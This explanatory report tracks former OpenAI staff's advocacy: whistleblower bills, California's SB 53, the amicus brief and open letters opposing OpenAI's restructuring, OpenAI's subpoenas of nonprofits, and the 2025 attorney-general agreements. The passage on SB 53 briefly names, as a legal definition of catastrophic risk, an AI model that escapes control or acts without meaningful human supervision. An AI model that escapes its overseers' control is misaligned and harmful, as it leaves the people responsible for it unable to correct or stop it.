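Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The co-sponsors included Brian Schatz, a Democrat who had led the senators' letter to Altman about the exit agreements, and Hawley, who had taken part in the September hearing.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees and independent contractors who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations to Congress, the Justice Department or their employer. A worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back, plus double back pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the announcement from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, says the bill would cover disclosures by current and former employees, and gives restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements as the reason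 for it. Former OpenAI staff had made such agreements a public issue a year earlier, so they probably influenced the bill, though Grassley needed little persuading.

Congress has been slow to act, as Saunders and Kokotajlo predicted. The Senate sent the AI Whistleblower Protection Act to the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee on the day Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it. Twenty-two organizations later urged the committee's chairman to support it, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office. LegisLetter showed no further action as of June 2026, and Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) did not list the bill among enacted laws that August. The bill will lapse if this Congress does not pass it before its term ends in early January 2027.

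### What SB 53 protects

Newsom signed a successor to SB 1047 exactly one year after the veto. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires much less of companies and relies mostly on disclosure. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, and developers must report serious safety incidents to the state. Unlike SB 1047, the law does not require annual audits or forbid companies to release a dangerous model.

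Its strongest whistleblower rules protect "covered employees," who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the law's disclosure rules, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk." A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human supervision, or escapes control.

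Covered employees may take such reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. The company may not make or enforce any contract or policy that prevents these reports, or punish anyone for making them. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, give monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with directors every quarter. The wording on this channel is nearly the same as in SB 1047.

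| Request by former staff in 2024 | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| No contracts that bar criticism over risks | Banned contracts that block reports to two state authorities | Bans contracts that block protected reports to officials or inside the company |
| No retaliation through vested equity | General ban on retaliation; equity not mentioned | General ban on retaliation; equity not mentioned |
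| Protection for warnings about lawful but dangerous conduct | Yes, including for contractors | Yes, for covered employees and catastrophic risks only |
| Anonymous route to the board | Internal channel, with quarterly reports to directors | The same, at large developers |
| Anonymous route to regulators and an independent expert body | No | No |
| Freedom to raise concerns in public | No | No |
| Protection for publishing confidential information as a last resort | No | No |

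Other employees have narrower protection. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California's general whistleblower law lets them report illegal conduct, which now includes violations of SB 53. A large developer now breaks the law if it fails to follow its published safety plan, and any employee may report that failure to the state. This fixes the problem Hilton had raised about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and it is probably SB 53's most useful change for the people who signed the Right to Warn letter.

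Early drafts of SB 53 gave whistleblower protections to all employees, contractors, board members and officers. Amendments in the first week of September 2025 excluded most of these people, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said AI companies had warned Wiener's team that insiders could do damage by revealing proprietary information. Wiener said he could not recall the details of the changes. Former staff had helped put these protections on the agenda the year before, but the companies seem to have had more influence over the final wording.

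SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk," so a covered employee can report, before anyone is hurt, that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The Public Press was therefore too harsh when it reported that the law protects employees only after harm has occurred, apart from predictions of a catastrophe by a rogue AI. The threshold is hard to apply in practice, because an employee who expects 40 deaths is not covered, and few people can say with confidence whether an untested model could kill 40 people or 60. LawAI worries that this uncertainty will deter reports. It also points out that the fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, though an employee can also sue for damages.

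LawAI doubts that "federal authority" in SB 53 includes members of Congress, so the law might also fail to protect a safety researcher who followed Saunders's example and volunteered similar information to senators.

The Right to Warn signers asked for protection for "current and former employees," but SB 53 does not mention former employees. People dismissed for a report they made while employed can still sue, because the retaliation happened while they were covered. An exit agreement that forbids reports to the attorney general would probably be illegal if a safety researcher signed it before leaving. The law is much less clear about people who first report after they have left, when they are no longer responsible for managing any risk. Kokotajlo had already resigned when he described the India test. Someone in his position today could not be sure that SB 53 would protect them from a lawsuit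 for disclosing confidential information, even if they took it to the attorney general instead of a newspaper.

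## The two joint filings of April 2025

The bills and testimony of 2024 dealt mainly with what employees may report about an AI company. In April 2025, former OpenAI staff turned to who should control such a company. On 11 April, 12 of them asked a federal judge to hear their views in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. On 23 April, ten joined more than 20 scholars, scientists and advocates in publishing a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Five people signed both documents.

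### The plan to end nonprofit control

OpenAI announced on 27 December 2024 that it wanted to turn its business arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also names a public purpose. According to the announcement, which *Not for Private Gain* quotes at length, the new corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business." The nonprofit would receive shares, which would make it very rich, and hire staff for charitable projects in health care, education and science. But it would lose the control over the business that its board had tried to use in November 2023.

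OpenAI wanted to restructure mainly to raise money. Since 2019 it had capped its investors' profits and promised everything above the cap to the nonprofit, but investors now wanted a simpler arrangement. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, reported that OpenAI had to finish the restructuring by the end of 2025 to secure all of a $40 billion funding round led by SoftBank.

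This cause was connected to their arguments about free speech the previous year. The Right to Warn signers had asked for a safe way to take concerns to the board, which is only useful if the board can act on them. Unlike the nonprofit's directors, the directors of a public benefit corporation must balance its public purpose against shareholders' financial interests, and only shareholders can sue them for getting the balance wrong. A safety researcher could be free to warn such a board, and the board could still have good legal reasons to release the model.

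The exit dispute had also made former staff less willing to trust OpenAI's promises. In 2019 the company had said that all investors and employees signed agreements putting its Charter, a statement of its principles, ahead of "some or all of their financial stake." Staff had therefore accepted that they might lose their equity for the sake of the mission. OpenAI later used that same equity to discourage departing staff from criticizing it, and now it wanted to remove the structure that put the mission first.

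### The amicus brief

Lessig, who had represented former staff since the dispute over the exit agreements, filed the papers in federal court in California. Eugene Volokh, another law professor, seems to have acted as local counsel. An amicus, or "friend of the court", brief comes from people who are not parties to a case, and a trial judge may refuse it. The 12 former employees had worked at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024, most in safety, alignment research or policy, according to Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*.

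Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had declined in March to block the restructuring while Musk's case continued, and OpenAI and Microsoft were asking her to dismiss his claims. The former employees filed to oppose dismissal, as MLex's *Former OpenAI employees say Microsoft, OpenAI should face Musk's US lawsuit* (2025) reported.

The former employees mainly argued that OpenAI had promised the people it hired that the nonprofit would stay in control. They said recruiters used the nonprofit structure to attract candidates who worried about AI safety, and that some of those candidates turned down Google or Anthropic because of it, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them and betrayed the nonprofit*. Lessig wrote that giving up that control would "breach the trust of employees, donors, and other stakeholders," as quoted in NBC San Diego's *Ex-OpenAI staffers support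 Musk's case against startup's effort to transform into for-profit*.

The Charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, any other safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. The former employees argued in court that a company controlled by shareholders could not credibly keep this promise, because they would want it to keep competing.

Two days earlier, in its filing of 9 April, OpenAI had told the same court almost the opposite, saying that the structure made it harder to attract and keep skilled people because competitors could offer conventional equity. Both accounts are believable. A researcher who was frightened of AGI in 2019 might have joined because of the nonprofit, while an engineer comparing job offers in 2025 might have seen the nonprofit as a risk to the value of the shares. If both are true, OpenAI was asking to drop a promise to people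 it had already hired so that it could hire different people.

### Markov's declaration

Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, wrote the most personal part of the filing, a three-page declaration. It is also the clearest account of how the exit agreements led someone to oppose the restructuring.

According to Futurism, Altman had told an all-staff meeting that he did not know about the non-disparagement clause. After Vox published the papers Altman had signed, Markov concluded that Altman had lied and was "very likely lying to employees about a number of other important topics," including OpenAI's commitment to its Charter. Managers had presented the Charter to staff as the basis for every strategic decision. Markov came to see it as a "smokescreen" that attracted idealistic employees without restraining the company, and the plan to restructure strengthened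 that view.

Markov's argument has a weakness, because Altman could have misled staff about one embarrassing clause and still believed in the Charter. A statement of principles can also help recruitment and be sincere. But Markov didn't need to prove the Charter had been a trick from the beginning. If staff could not rely on what Altman told them, they had more reason to want a duty that someone outside the company could enforce.

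Markov's new job at a competitor is a reason for caution about his motives, but he also had a financial reason not to sign. He told Goldman that a large part of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood "to lose a lot of money" if Musk won. He also wrote on X that the filing had "nothing to do with Elon Musk and everything to do with the public interest." Other signers who still held OpenAI equity would have been in a similar position, since the company wanted to restructure to make its equity more attractive.

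### Why the judge refused the brief

Gonzalez Rogers turned the former employees down in a footnote to her ruling on the motions to dismiss. She wrote that their brief contained factual assertions and "does not assist the Court's understanding of the legal issues."

When a defendant asks for dismissal, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid legal claim, so more facts from people outside the case can't help at that stage. The former employees had offered a history of meetings, statements and promises. Courts normally hear such evidence from witnesses whom the other side can question, and Musk's lawyers presented it that way a year later when they called Campbell to testify.

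The judge had earlier accepted a brief from Encode, an advocacy group, and timing probably explains most of the difference between that decision and the refusal. Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) supported Musk's request to stop the restructuring before trial, and a judge weighs facts and the public interest when deciding such a request. Encode had no inside knowledge and wrote mainly about the public interest. The former staff knew far more about OpenAI, but they filed at a stage when the judge could not use what they knew.

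She did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises to staff. The former employees had already reached a large audience, because reporters covered the brief and Markov's accusations the day Lessig filed them.

### How the letter to the attorneys general came about

The Not For Private Gain letter had three main authors, according to Obsolete, and only one of them had worked at OpenAI. Page Hedley, a lawyer, left the company in 2018, long before the wave of departures in 2024, and had recently left an AI policy job at Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. Sunny Gandhi was political director of Encode, which had filed a brief in the same dispute in December. Tyler Whitmer, the founder of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had been one of Encode's lawyers on that brief.

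They sent the 25-page letter to Rob Bonta of California and Kathleen Jennings of Delaware on Thursday 17 April and published it the following Wednesday. They knew about Lessig's brief of 11 April, which the letter's footnotes cite, and Lessig himself signed the letter as a Harvard professor. There is no evidence that the same people planned the two documents together.

The letter also let critics of the restructuring oppose it without supporting Musk. Hedley told the Associated Press that some signers backed Musk's lawsuit while others were "understandably cynical," because he ran a competing AI company. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, said he was happy to see an effort "that does not involve Elon Musk." Separation from Musk was also tactically sensible, because Bonta's office had just refused to let him sue in the name of the state and had mentioned his apparent personal and financial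 interests.

The ten former employees had somewhat different reasons for signing. Hedley feared that commercial pressure to rush safety tests would grow just when nobody could tell the company to stop anymore. Anish Tondwalkar, a software engineer who left in 2024, emphasized the Charter's promise to stop competing and help another project, and said OpenAI's safeguards could "vanish overnight."

### What the signers asked for

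They asked the attorneys general to do two things: get answers from OpenAI, and stop the restructuring as planned.

The letter lists 13 questions. Several are about the board's reasons, including one about what had changed since May 2023, when Altman told Congress that the structure kept OpenAI focused on its mission. Others are about whether any director would gain equity, who would own AGI if OpenAI built it, and who could act if the new corporation harmed the public.

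The signers wanted to keep six safeguards:

- The mission comes before profit and before winning the race to AGI.
- OpenAI's leaders owe a legal duty to the mission, which the attorneys general can enforce.
- Investors' profits stay capped, and the excess benefits humanity.
- A majority of the board is independent.
- The Charter's promise to stop competing and assist a safer project remains.
- AGI belongs to the nonprofit or a similar body.

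They also asked for a stronger nonprofit board, with its own staff and budget, relevant expertise and regular information from management. They asked the attorneys general to remove any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision on the restructuring. These requests are a sensible response to the board's defeat in November 2023, because restoring the old structure alone would have left the board too weak to use its powers.

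A separate coalition of more than 50 California nonprofit leaders had petitioned Bonta on 9 April, mainly to make sure that OpenAI's nonprofit received fair value for what it gave up. In their most original argument, the former staff and their co-signers said that no price could be fair, because the nonprofit exists to make sure that AGI benefits humanity and money would not buy back comparable influence over a leading AI company. They compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works.

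Garrison Lovely, who writes Obsolete, was sympathetic but thought of an exception. An independent nonprofit with $150 billion could lobby for binding limits on every AI company, which might do more for the mission than controlling one company that competitors can overtake. This is a serious objection to "no price," although OpenAI was not proposing such an arrangement.

OpenAI could also have used the letter's own evidence against it. To show that the company was not an obviously safer builder of AGI than its competitors, the signers listed rushed tests, the unfulfilled promise of computing power, lobbying against regulation and the exit agreements, all of which happened under nonprofit control. The signers anticipated this objection in a footnote and answered that when a company breaks an enforceable commitment, the remedy is to enforce it. That reply is good only if the attorneys general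 were willing to enforce the commitments, and until then they had taken no public action on any of these things.

The signers had a stronger case when they questioned whether the change was necessary. Investors objected to the profit caps, but OpenAI never explained why simplifying its finances also required ending the nonprofit's control. Luigi Zingales, a University of Chicago economist who signed, doubted that even the caps were a problem. He wrote that a limit of 100 times the money invested "does not really constrain its ability to raise funds."

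### OpenAI's replies and the change of plan

OpenAI responded to the brief by saying that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that its mission would stay the same. This did not address the brief's objection that the nonprofit would continue to exist but lose control of the business.

The company also pointed out that Anthropic and Musk's xAI were public benefit corporations, and that some of the former employees now worked at Anthropic. It repeated both points when the letter appeared. The campaign then told Goldman that none of the former OpenAI staff who had signed the letter worked at Anthropic. The comparison with competitors fairly described ordinary industry practice, but neither Anthropic nor xAI had started as a charity with obligations to the public.

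On 5 May, 12 days after the letter became public, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The Associated Press (2025) reported that Altman told employees the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the offices of both attorneys general.

There is little evidence that the letter changed OpenAI's restructuring plan. Jennings had said in the autumn of 2024 that she would review any such transaction, and Bonta's office had asked OpenAI for information before the end of that year. The "civic leaders" Altman mentioned may have been the people behind the petition of 9 April, or others. OpenAI was also already looking for ways to keep the nonprofit involved. In February, the Financial Times had reported that the company was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly as a defense against Musk's takeover bid. The letter may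 have strengthened the attorneys general's position by giving them a detailed legal argument from well-known people. But they had the power to block the deal, so OpenAI had reason to compromise with them even without the letter.

The new plan also retreated less than the headlines suggested. OpenAI still intended to create a public benefit corporation, and now said explicitly that it would remove the profit caps. On 12 May, Hedley, Whitmer and three others sent the attorneys general a second letter, Not For Private Gain (2025), which called the announcement a possible step in the right direction. They explained that electing a company's directors does not give a shareholder the power to manage it. The nonprofit's board could choose the new directors, but those directors would still have to weigh shareholders' interests against the mission. Because the attorneys general supervise charities,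 they could oversee the business only as far as the nonprofit's own powers extended.

The five asked that the new corporation's founding document include a clause putting the mission first. They also wanted either strong powers for the nonprofit, including the power to dismiss executives and directors, or some other independent means of enforcement. Semafor's *OpenAI’s for-profit plan switch isn’t enough, opponents say* (2025) covered their objections.

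OpenAI's lawyers defended the updated plan in a 13-page letter to Bonta on 15 May, which Obsolete obtained. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025) responded to the claims of the nonprofits and labor leaders, not to those of its former employees. The Not For Private Gain campaign judged the restructuring completed that October to be contrary to the mission but much better than the original plan in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

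### Who signed which document

The table lists every former OpenAI employee who put their name to the Right to Warn letter, the brief or the Not For Private Gain letter. The names for the letters come from the letters themselves. The names for the brief come from NBC San Diego and Goldman, whose lists agree. Goldman counted nine former employees on the April letter because she left out Hedley.

| Former employee | Time at OpenAI | Right to Warn, June 2024 | Brief, 11 April 2025 | Letter, 23 April 2025 |
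|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Hilton | 2018–2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2022–2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Steven Adler | 2020–2024 | | Yes | Yes |
| Gretchen Krueger | 2019–2024 | | Yes | Yes |
| Girish Sastry | 2019–2024 | | Yes | Yes |
| William Saunders | Left in 2024 | Yes | Yes | |
| Carroll Wainwright | Left by June 2024 | Yes | Yes | |
| Rosie Campbell | 2021–2024 | | Yes | |
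| Neil Chowdhury | Left by the end of 2024 | | Yes | |
| Todor Markov | Left by the end of 2024 | | Yes | |
| Richard Ngo | Left in 2024 | | Yes | |
| Jeffrey Wu | Left in 2024 | | Yes | |
| Scott Aaronson | 2022–2024 | | | Yes |
| Page Hedley | 2017–2018 | | | Yes |
| Ryan Lowe | 2019–2024 | | | Yes |
| Nisan Stiennon | 2018–2020 | | | Yes |
| Anish Tondwalkar | 2023–2024 | | | Yes |
| Daniel Ziegler | 2018–2021 | Yes | | |
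| Total: 18 people | | 5 | 12 | 10 |

Only Hilton and Kokotajlo signed all three documents, and 11 of the 18 signed just one. Continuity was strongest between the Right to Warn letter and the brief. Of the five former employees who signed the letter by name in 2024, all but Ziegler also signed the brief.

The Right to Warn letter also had six anonymous signers from OpenAI, two of whom had already left. Some of them may have signed under their own names in 2025, so the table probably understates the overlap and can't show how many people first spoke up that year. As many as ten people could have signed both the Right to Warn letter and the brief, and as many as five could have signed all three documents. If none of the anonymous signers used their names in 2025, 24 people with OpenAI experience signed at least one of the three documents.

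### What held the signers together

The exit dispute explains some of the group's anger but not who joined it. Hedley left before OpenAI introduced the equity provision. Adler, Campbell and Ngo left in the autumn of 2024, after the company had dropped non-disparagement clauses from its standard papers. Markov was still on the staff during the dispute and describes hearing Altman's explanation. For people like these, the agreements mattered mostly as evidence about the leadership, and even an employee who never had to sign one could draw conclusions from them. The exit agreements are one of six complaints in the April letter.

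Having the same lawyer mattered more for the brief than for the letter. Twelve people needed someone to draft the brief, file it and advise them on what they could safely disclose, and Lessig already knew the contracts. It is unclear how many of the 12 were among his 15 clients in June 2024. Sharing a lawyer is weak evidence of a lasting tie, since any group that files a single brief will share one. Half of the former employees on the April letter had not joined Lessig's filing, and three other people led the drafting of the letter.

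The lists of signers match old working relationships more closely. Adler and Campbell had run tests for dangerous capabilities together, and Kokotajlo and Ngo had both worked on governance research. Eight of the ten former employees who signed the April letter were at OpenAI at some point in 2023. In a company of OpenAI's size, that alone is weak evidence that they worked together, but most of the brief's signers came from its much smaller safety and policy staff.

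The overlap between the two documents gives a rough estimate of how many former employees were willing to sign something of this kind. Twelve people signed the brief, ten signed the letter, and five signed both. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two samples, and the same method gives about 24 people here (12 × 10 ÷ 5). The real number was probably higher, because the method assumes that signing one document did not make people more likely to sign the other, and it probably did. Even 50 would be a small share of the people who had worked at OpenAI by then.

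Former team membership also can't fully explain who signed, because the best-known team leaders, Leike and Brundage, signed neither the brief nor the letter. Both shared the signers' concerns about the restructuring. Leike wrote that the nonprofit "needs to uphold the OpenAI mission," and Brundage warned that it was gradually losing control. Leike's job at Anthropic doesn't by itself explain why he didn't sign, because Markov also worked there and signed the brief.

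Ties through the effective altruism community are the hardest of these to test. Ziegler had links to it, and Longview, Hedley's former employer, has close connections with it. Such contacts could explain how someone who left in 2018 came to recruit people who joined years later, but so could ordinary professional acquaintance, since AI policy is a small field that overlaps heavily with effective altruism. No public source shows how many of the 18 consider themselves part of the movement. Ties to the movement also can't explain the involvement of the economists and law professors who signed the April letter, most of whom had no obvious connection with it.

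Most likely, a few dozen people knew one another from safety and policy work, distrusted OpenAI's leadership for overlapping reasons, and signed when someone they trusted brought them a finished document. The organizers changed from one document to the next. Hedley was the only former employee to sign the campaign's second letter, in May, by which time he was a senior adviser at the Forecasting Research Institute (Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2025, *Page Hedley and Gad Weiss on OpenAI’s Latest Corporate Governance Pivot*). He was also the only former employee to sign its November statement, alongside three people from Encode and Whitmer's legal group.

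## The advocacy groups that worked with former staff

Hedley signed the Not For Private Gain campaign's November 2025 statement with staff from two small nonprofits, Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST). A third, The Midas Project, investigated OpenAI and publicized its findings. Former staff could offer these groups inside knowledge and credibility, but most had other jobs and could not spend months on a bill or a legal argument.

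### What each group supplied

Encode specialized in political campaigning. According to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025), Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, when she was 15, and by October 2025 it had three full-time employees. Revanur, who was still in college, was not one of them. Encode's funders include the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organization of eBay's founder. Encode worked on both causes that former staff had taken up. It co-sponsored SB 53, the California law with whistleblower protections, and had opposed OpenAI's restructuring in court since December 2024.

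LASST, Tyler Whitmer's group, did legal drafting. The campaign needed this work even more after OpenAI changed its plan in May 2025, because the campaign's case then depended on finer points about what nonprofit control means. Three people signed for LASST in September 2026. It is unclear who funds the group.

Tyler Johnston founded The Midas Project and was its only employee, doing research and publicity from Oklahoma. He told Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, that the group had taken in less than $75,000 the year before.

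Organizations that advise whistleblowers work more privately. AIWI helps individual AI employees decide whether and how to raise a concern, and tracks which companies publish their internal whistleblowing policies. Lessig and the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto gave legal help of this kind in 2024. The effect of such advice is hard to judge because, when it works, an employee may raise a problem with a manager who fixes it, and nobody outside the company hears about it.

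### The OpenAI Files and the open letter

In June 2025 The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the political power of large technology companies, published *The OpenAI Files*. It is a 50-page report on how OpenAI changed from a little-known nonprofit into a commercial giant. Johnston drew partly on confidential conversations with former employees and other people close to the company, according to Field.

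This gave former staff a way to contribute without signing anything. Someone who still held OpenAI equity, or had friends there, could describe events to Johnston and stay anonymous. But readers cannot tell how many former employees took part, or whether most of them had also signed the brief and the letter in April.

More than 10,000 people signed the August 2025 open letter asking OpenAI to be transparent about its restructuring. Johnston has said that he organized it with many of the civic groups OpenAI had invited to "listening sessions" about its plans, and Encode also took part. Former staff seem to have had a small role, since neither Johnston nor other accounts of the campaign credit them with organizing it. Ten former employees had made up a third of the signatories of the April letter, but they would have been barely noticeable among 10,000. The August letter was also evidence that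 ordinary people cared about a dispute over corporate structure, which mattered to Rob Bonta and Kathleen Jennings, the elected attorneys general of California and Delaware.

### Coalitions that former staff did not lead

The California charities that petitioned Bonta in April 2025 are campaigning as EyesOnOpenAI. Their coalition has more than 50 members from philanthropy, organized labor and civic groups, including LatinoProsperity and TechEquity. Their main concern has been the nonprofit's assets, which they regard as belonging to the public. Nonprofit Quarterly reported that they did not think OpenAI's announced plan to keep the nonprofit in charge would be enough to protect the assets or the mission.

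In the press release *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (Economic Security Project, 2026), the coalition calls itself one of the driving forces behind OpenAI's decision to keep nonprofit control. Its claim is at least as strong as the Not For Private Gain campaign's because it went to Bonta first, though both groups were pressing officials who had already begun to investigate.

The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) supported AB 501, a California bill that might have blocked the restructuring. OpenAI tried to subpoena CANI about its funding and then filed a complaint with the state's Fair Political Practices Commission. The company accused CANI of breaking lobbying laws and hiding ties to Musk, according to NewsTalk 98.7's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk*. CANI called itself a grassroots organization and said its funders included Lessig and the family of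 Suchir Balaji, an OpenAI engineer who had criticized the company before he died in 2024. CANI therefore had links to former staff, though none of the 18 people who signed the joint documents of 2024 and 2025 is known to have run it.

### The subpoenas

Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, was having dinner at home one evening in August 2025 when a sheriff's deputy arrived with a subpoena from OpenAI. On 19 August, a process server went to Johnston's home in Oklahoma while he was away in California. Each man received one subpoena for himself and another for his organization.

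OpenAI sent subpoenas as part of its defense against Musk's lawsuit. A subpoena is a legal demand for evidence, and parties to a lawsuit can send one to people who are not involved in it. By 20 October, at least seven nonprofits had said they had received one.

| Recipient | What it had been doing | What OpenAI wanted besides links to Musk |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | April and August letters; SB 53; brief in Musk's case | All its funders; everything on SB 53 and on OpenAI's structure |
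| LASST | April letter | Everything on SB 1047, AB 501 and OpenAI's structure |
| The Midas Project | *The OpenAI Files*; August letter | All its funders; everything on OpenAI's structure |
| Ekō, a campaign group | Petition to protect OpenAI's nonprofit mission | Everything on OpenAI's structure |
| San Francisco Foundation | Asked Bonta to protect the nonprofit's assets | Everything on OpenAI's structure; links to Meta |
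| Future of Life Institute | Campaigns on large-scale AI risks | Details not public; the institute called the demands "quite broad" |
| CANI | Supported AB 501 | Its funding |

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, published the nine requests to Encode, and thezvi reprinted them in *OpenAI #15*. Five were limited to dealings with Musk, Meta or the Future of Life Institute. In the other four, which were much broader, OpenAI asked for the names of all of Encode's donors, with amounts and dates, and for every document Encode had about OpenAI's governance, SB 53 or any attempt to buy the company.

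Former staff had reason to worry about these requests even though they did not receive them. Calvin said OpenAI had asked for private messages with former employees, and Johnston said it had in effect demanded a list of everyone he had talked to about the restructuring. Attorney-client privilege protects what a former employee tells a lawyer such as Lessig to get legal advice, but usually not what they tell a campaigner. If the groups had complied, OpenAI could have learned who had spoken to Johnston for *The OpenAI Files*.

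### OpenAI's suspicion of Musk

OpenAI had some grounds for asking about Musk. He was suing the company, ran a competitor and had offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI in February 2025. OpenAI had filed counterclaims accusing him of harassment, and secret payments from him to its critics would have been relevant to those claims. OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary said the groups "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" when someone asks who funds them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

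The evidence for a connection was thin, however. OpenAI was suspicious of CANI partly because its chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The owners, an elderly couple, explained that the street used to be called Tesla Street. Calvin said that Encode had never spoken to Musk or received money from him. Johnston said that if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish." The San Francisco Foundation had already told OpenAI's representatives, at a meeting months earlier, that it had no relationship with Musk. (The Future of Life Institute does have a past connection, because Musk gave it $10 million for AI safety research in 2015.)

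Kwon argued that Encode had invited questions by filing a brief on Musk's side without fully disclosing who funded it. Michael Page, a litigator and former OpenAI employee, replied that the brief contained funding information. Both could be right, since funding statements in briefs usually cover who paid for the brief, not who pays the organization's salaries. Page had worked on the Not For Private Gain letter. Among the former employees who signed it, only Page Hedley fits this description.

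Page's better argument was about the other recipients. LASST, The Midas Project and Ekō had filed nothing in Musk's case. Like Encode, they had campaigned against the restructuring, and Page noted that all four had criticized Musk in public. Kwon's second post supports the view that they were subpoenaed for their campaigning, because it explained the subpoenas by saying that the groups had run campaigns "backing [Musk's] opposition" to the restructuring. By that standard, anyone who shared Musk's view of the restructuring could be his agent. The April letter went to the attorneys general partly to keep the effort separate from Musk's lawsuit, but two of the organizations behind it received subpoenas in that lawsuit anyway.

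Kwon also defended the request about SB 53. He wrote that requests for "all" documents are standard, that lawyers on both sides then narrow them, and that OpenAI had not opposed the bill. But OpenAI had urged Newsom to treat a company as compliant with the state's rules if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice. Calvin thought this could have exempted OpenAI from key requirements. He kept quiet about the subpoena's demands on SB 53 until Newsom had signed the law, so that the dispute would not overshadow it.

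The subpoenas were costly for such small groups, even though the groups handed over little. Encode's lawyers worked for free, which Calvin estimated saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston tried to buy legal insurance afterward, but every insurer he approached turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees.

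### Reactions from staff and from the courts

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, criticized the company the day Calvin went public, writing that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his whole career. He had called the Right to Warn letter "a serious error" in 2024, but he now described Kokotajlo as "genuinely heroic" for standing up to the exit agreements, which he considered OpenAI's worst crisis so far. He concluded from that crisis that the company could lose all trust if it even seemed to target "the little guy."

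Former staff disagreed about how bad the subpoenas were. Steven Adler was glad that Calvin had spoken, and suspected that almost nobody at OpenAI knew about such tactics. When the journalist Timothy Lee called the tactics "scorched-earth," Richard Ngo, who had signed the April brief with Adler, objected that the phrase was "extremely hyperbolic." Lee answered that he had covered such cases for 20 years and had never heard of a company behaving like this.

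thezvi pointed out that OpenAI had corrected the exit agreements within days but now defended what it had done. One likely reason is that current staff had a personal interest in the earlier dispute, because they would face the same papers when they left. The subpoenas affected only people outside the company. Employees could sympathize with Calvin, but few had any reason to threaten to leave over him.

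No court is known to have ruled on whether the nonprofits had to comply. In August a magistrate judge who had allowed OpenAI to investigate Musk's bid said the court was reconsidering, "having seen the scope of the discovery" the company was attempting. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that on 29 August the judge blocked further demands for evidence about the bid and any involvement by Meta. The ruling weakened some of the requests to Encode but did not cover those about funders, SB 53 or OpenAI's structure. Encode sent a formal objection and refused to hand over documents. Calvin said OpenAI never replied. In October Kwon wrote that the period for gathering evidence had closed and that the matter was over.

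### The October 2025 agreements

Bonta and Jennings let the restructuring go ahead in late October 2025 in return for 20 concessions, by the count in Not For Private Gain (2026). The concessions are set out in a memorandum with California and a parallel statement from Delaware. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the new public benefit corporation and can remove them. On safety and security issues, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety and security committee of the nonprofit's board can require the company to reduce risks or halt a release, and the committee's chair does not sit on the corporation's board. OpenAI also promised to adopt its Charter as the corporation's principles, give the nonprofit the staff and resources it needs, publish a yearly report on its progress toward the mission, and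 within a year name a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. The corporation's founding document puts the mission first in safety and security decisions, whereas the campaign had asked in May for one that did so in general.

### Checking whether OpenAI keeps its promises

After the agreements, the campaign shifted from trying to stop the transaction to monitoring the company. In September 2026 it published a review of all 20 commitments.

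| Rating in the September 2026 update | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The nonprofit appoints the company's directors; its safety committee can halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Regular meetings with the attorneys general; yearly training for people on both boards |
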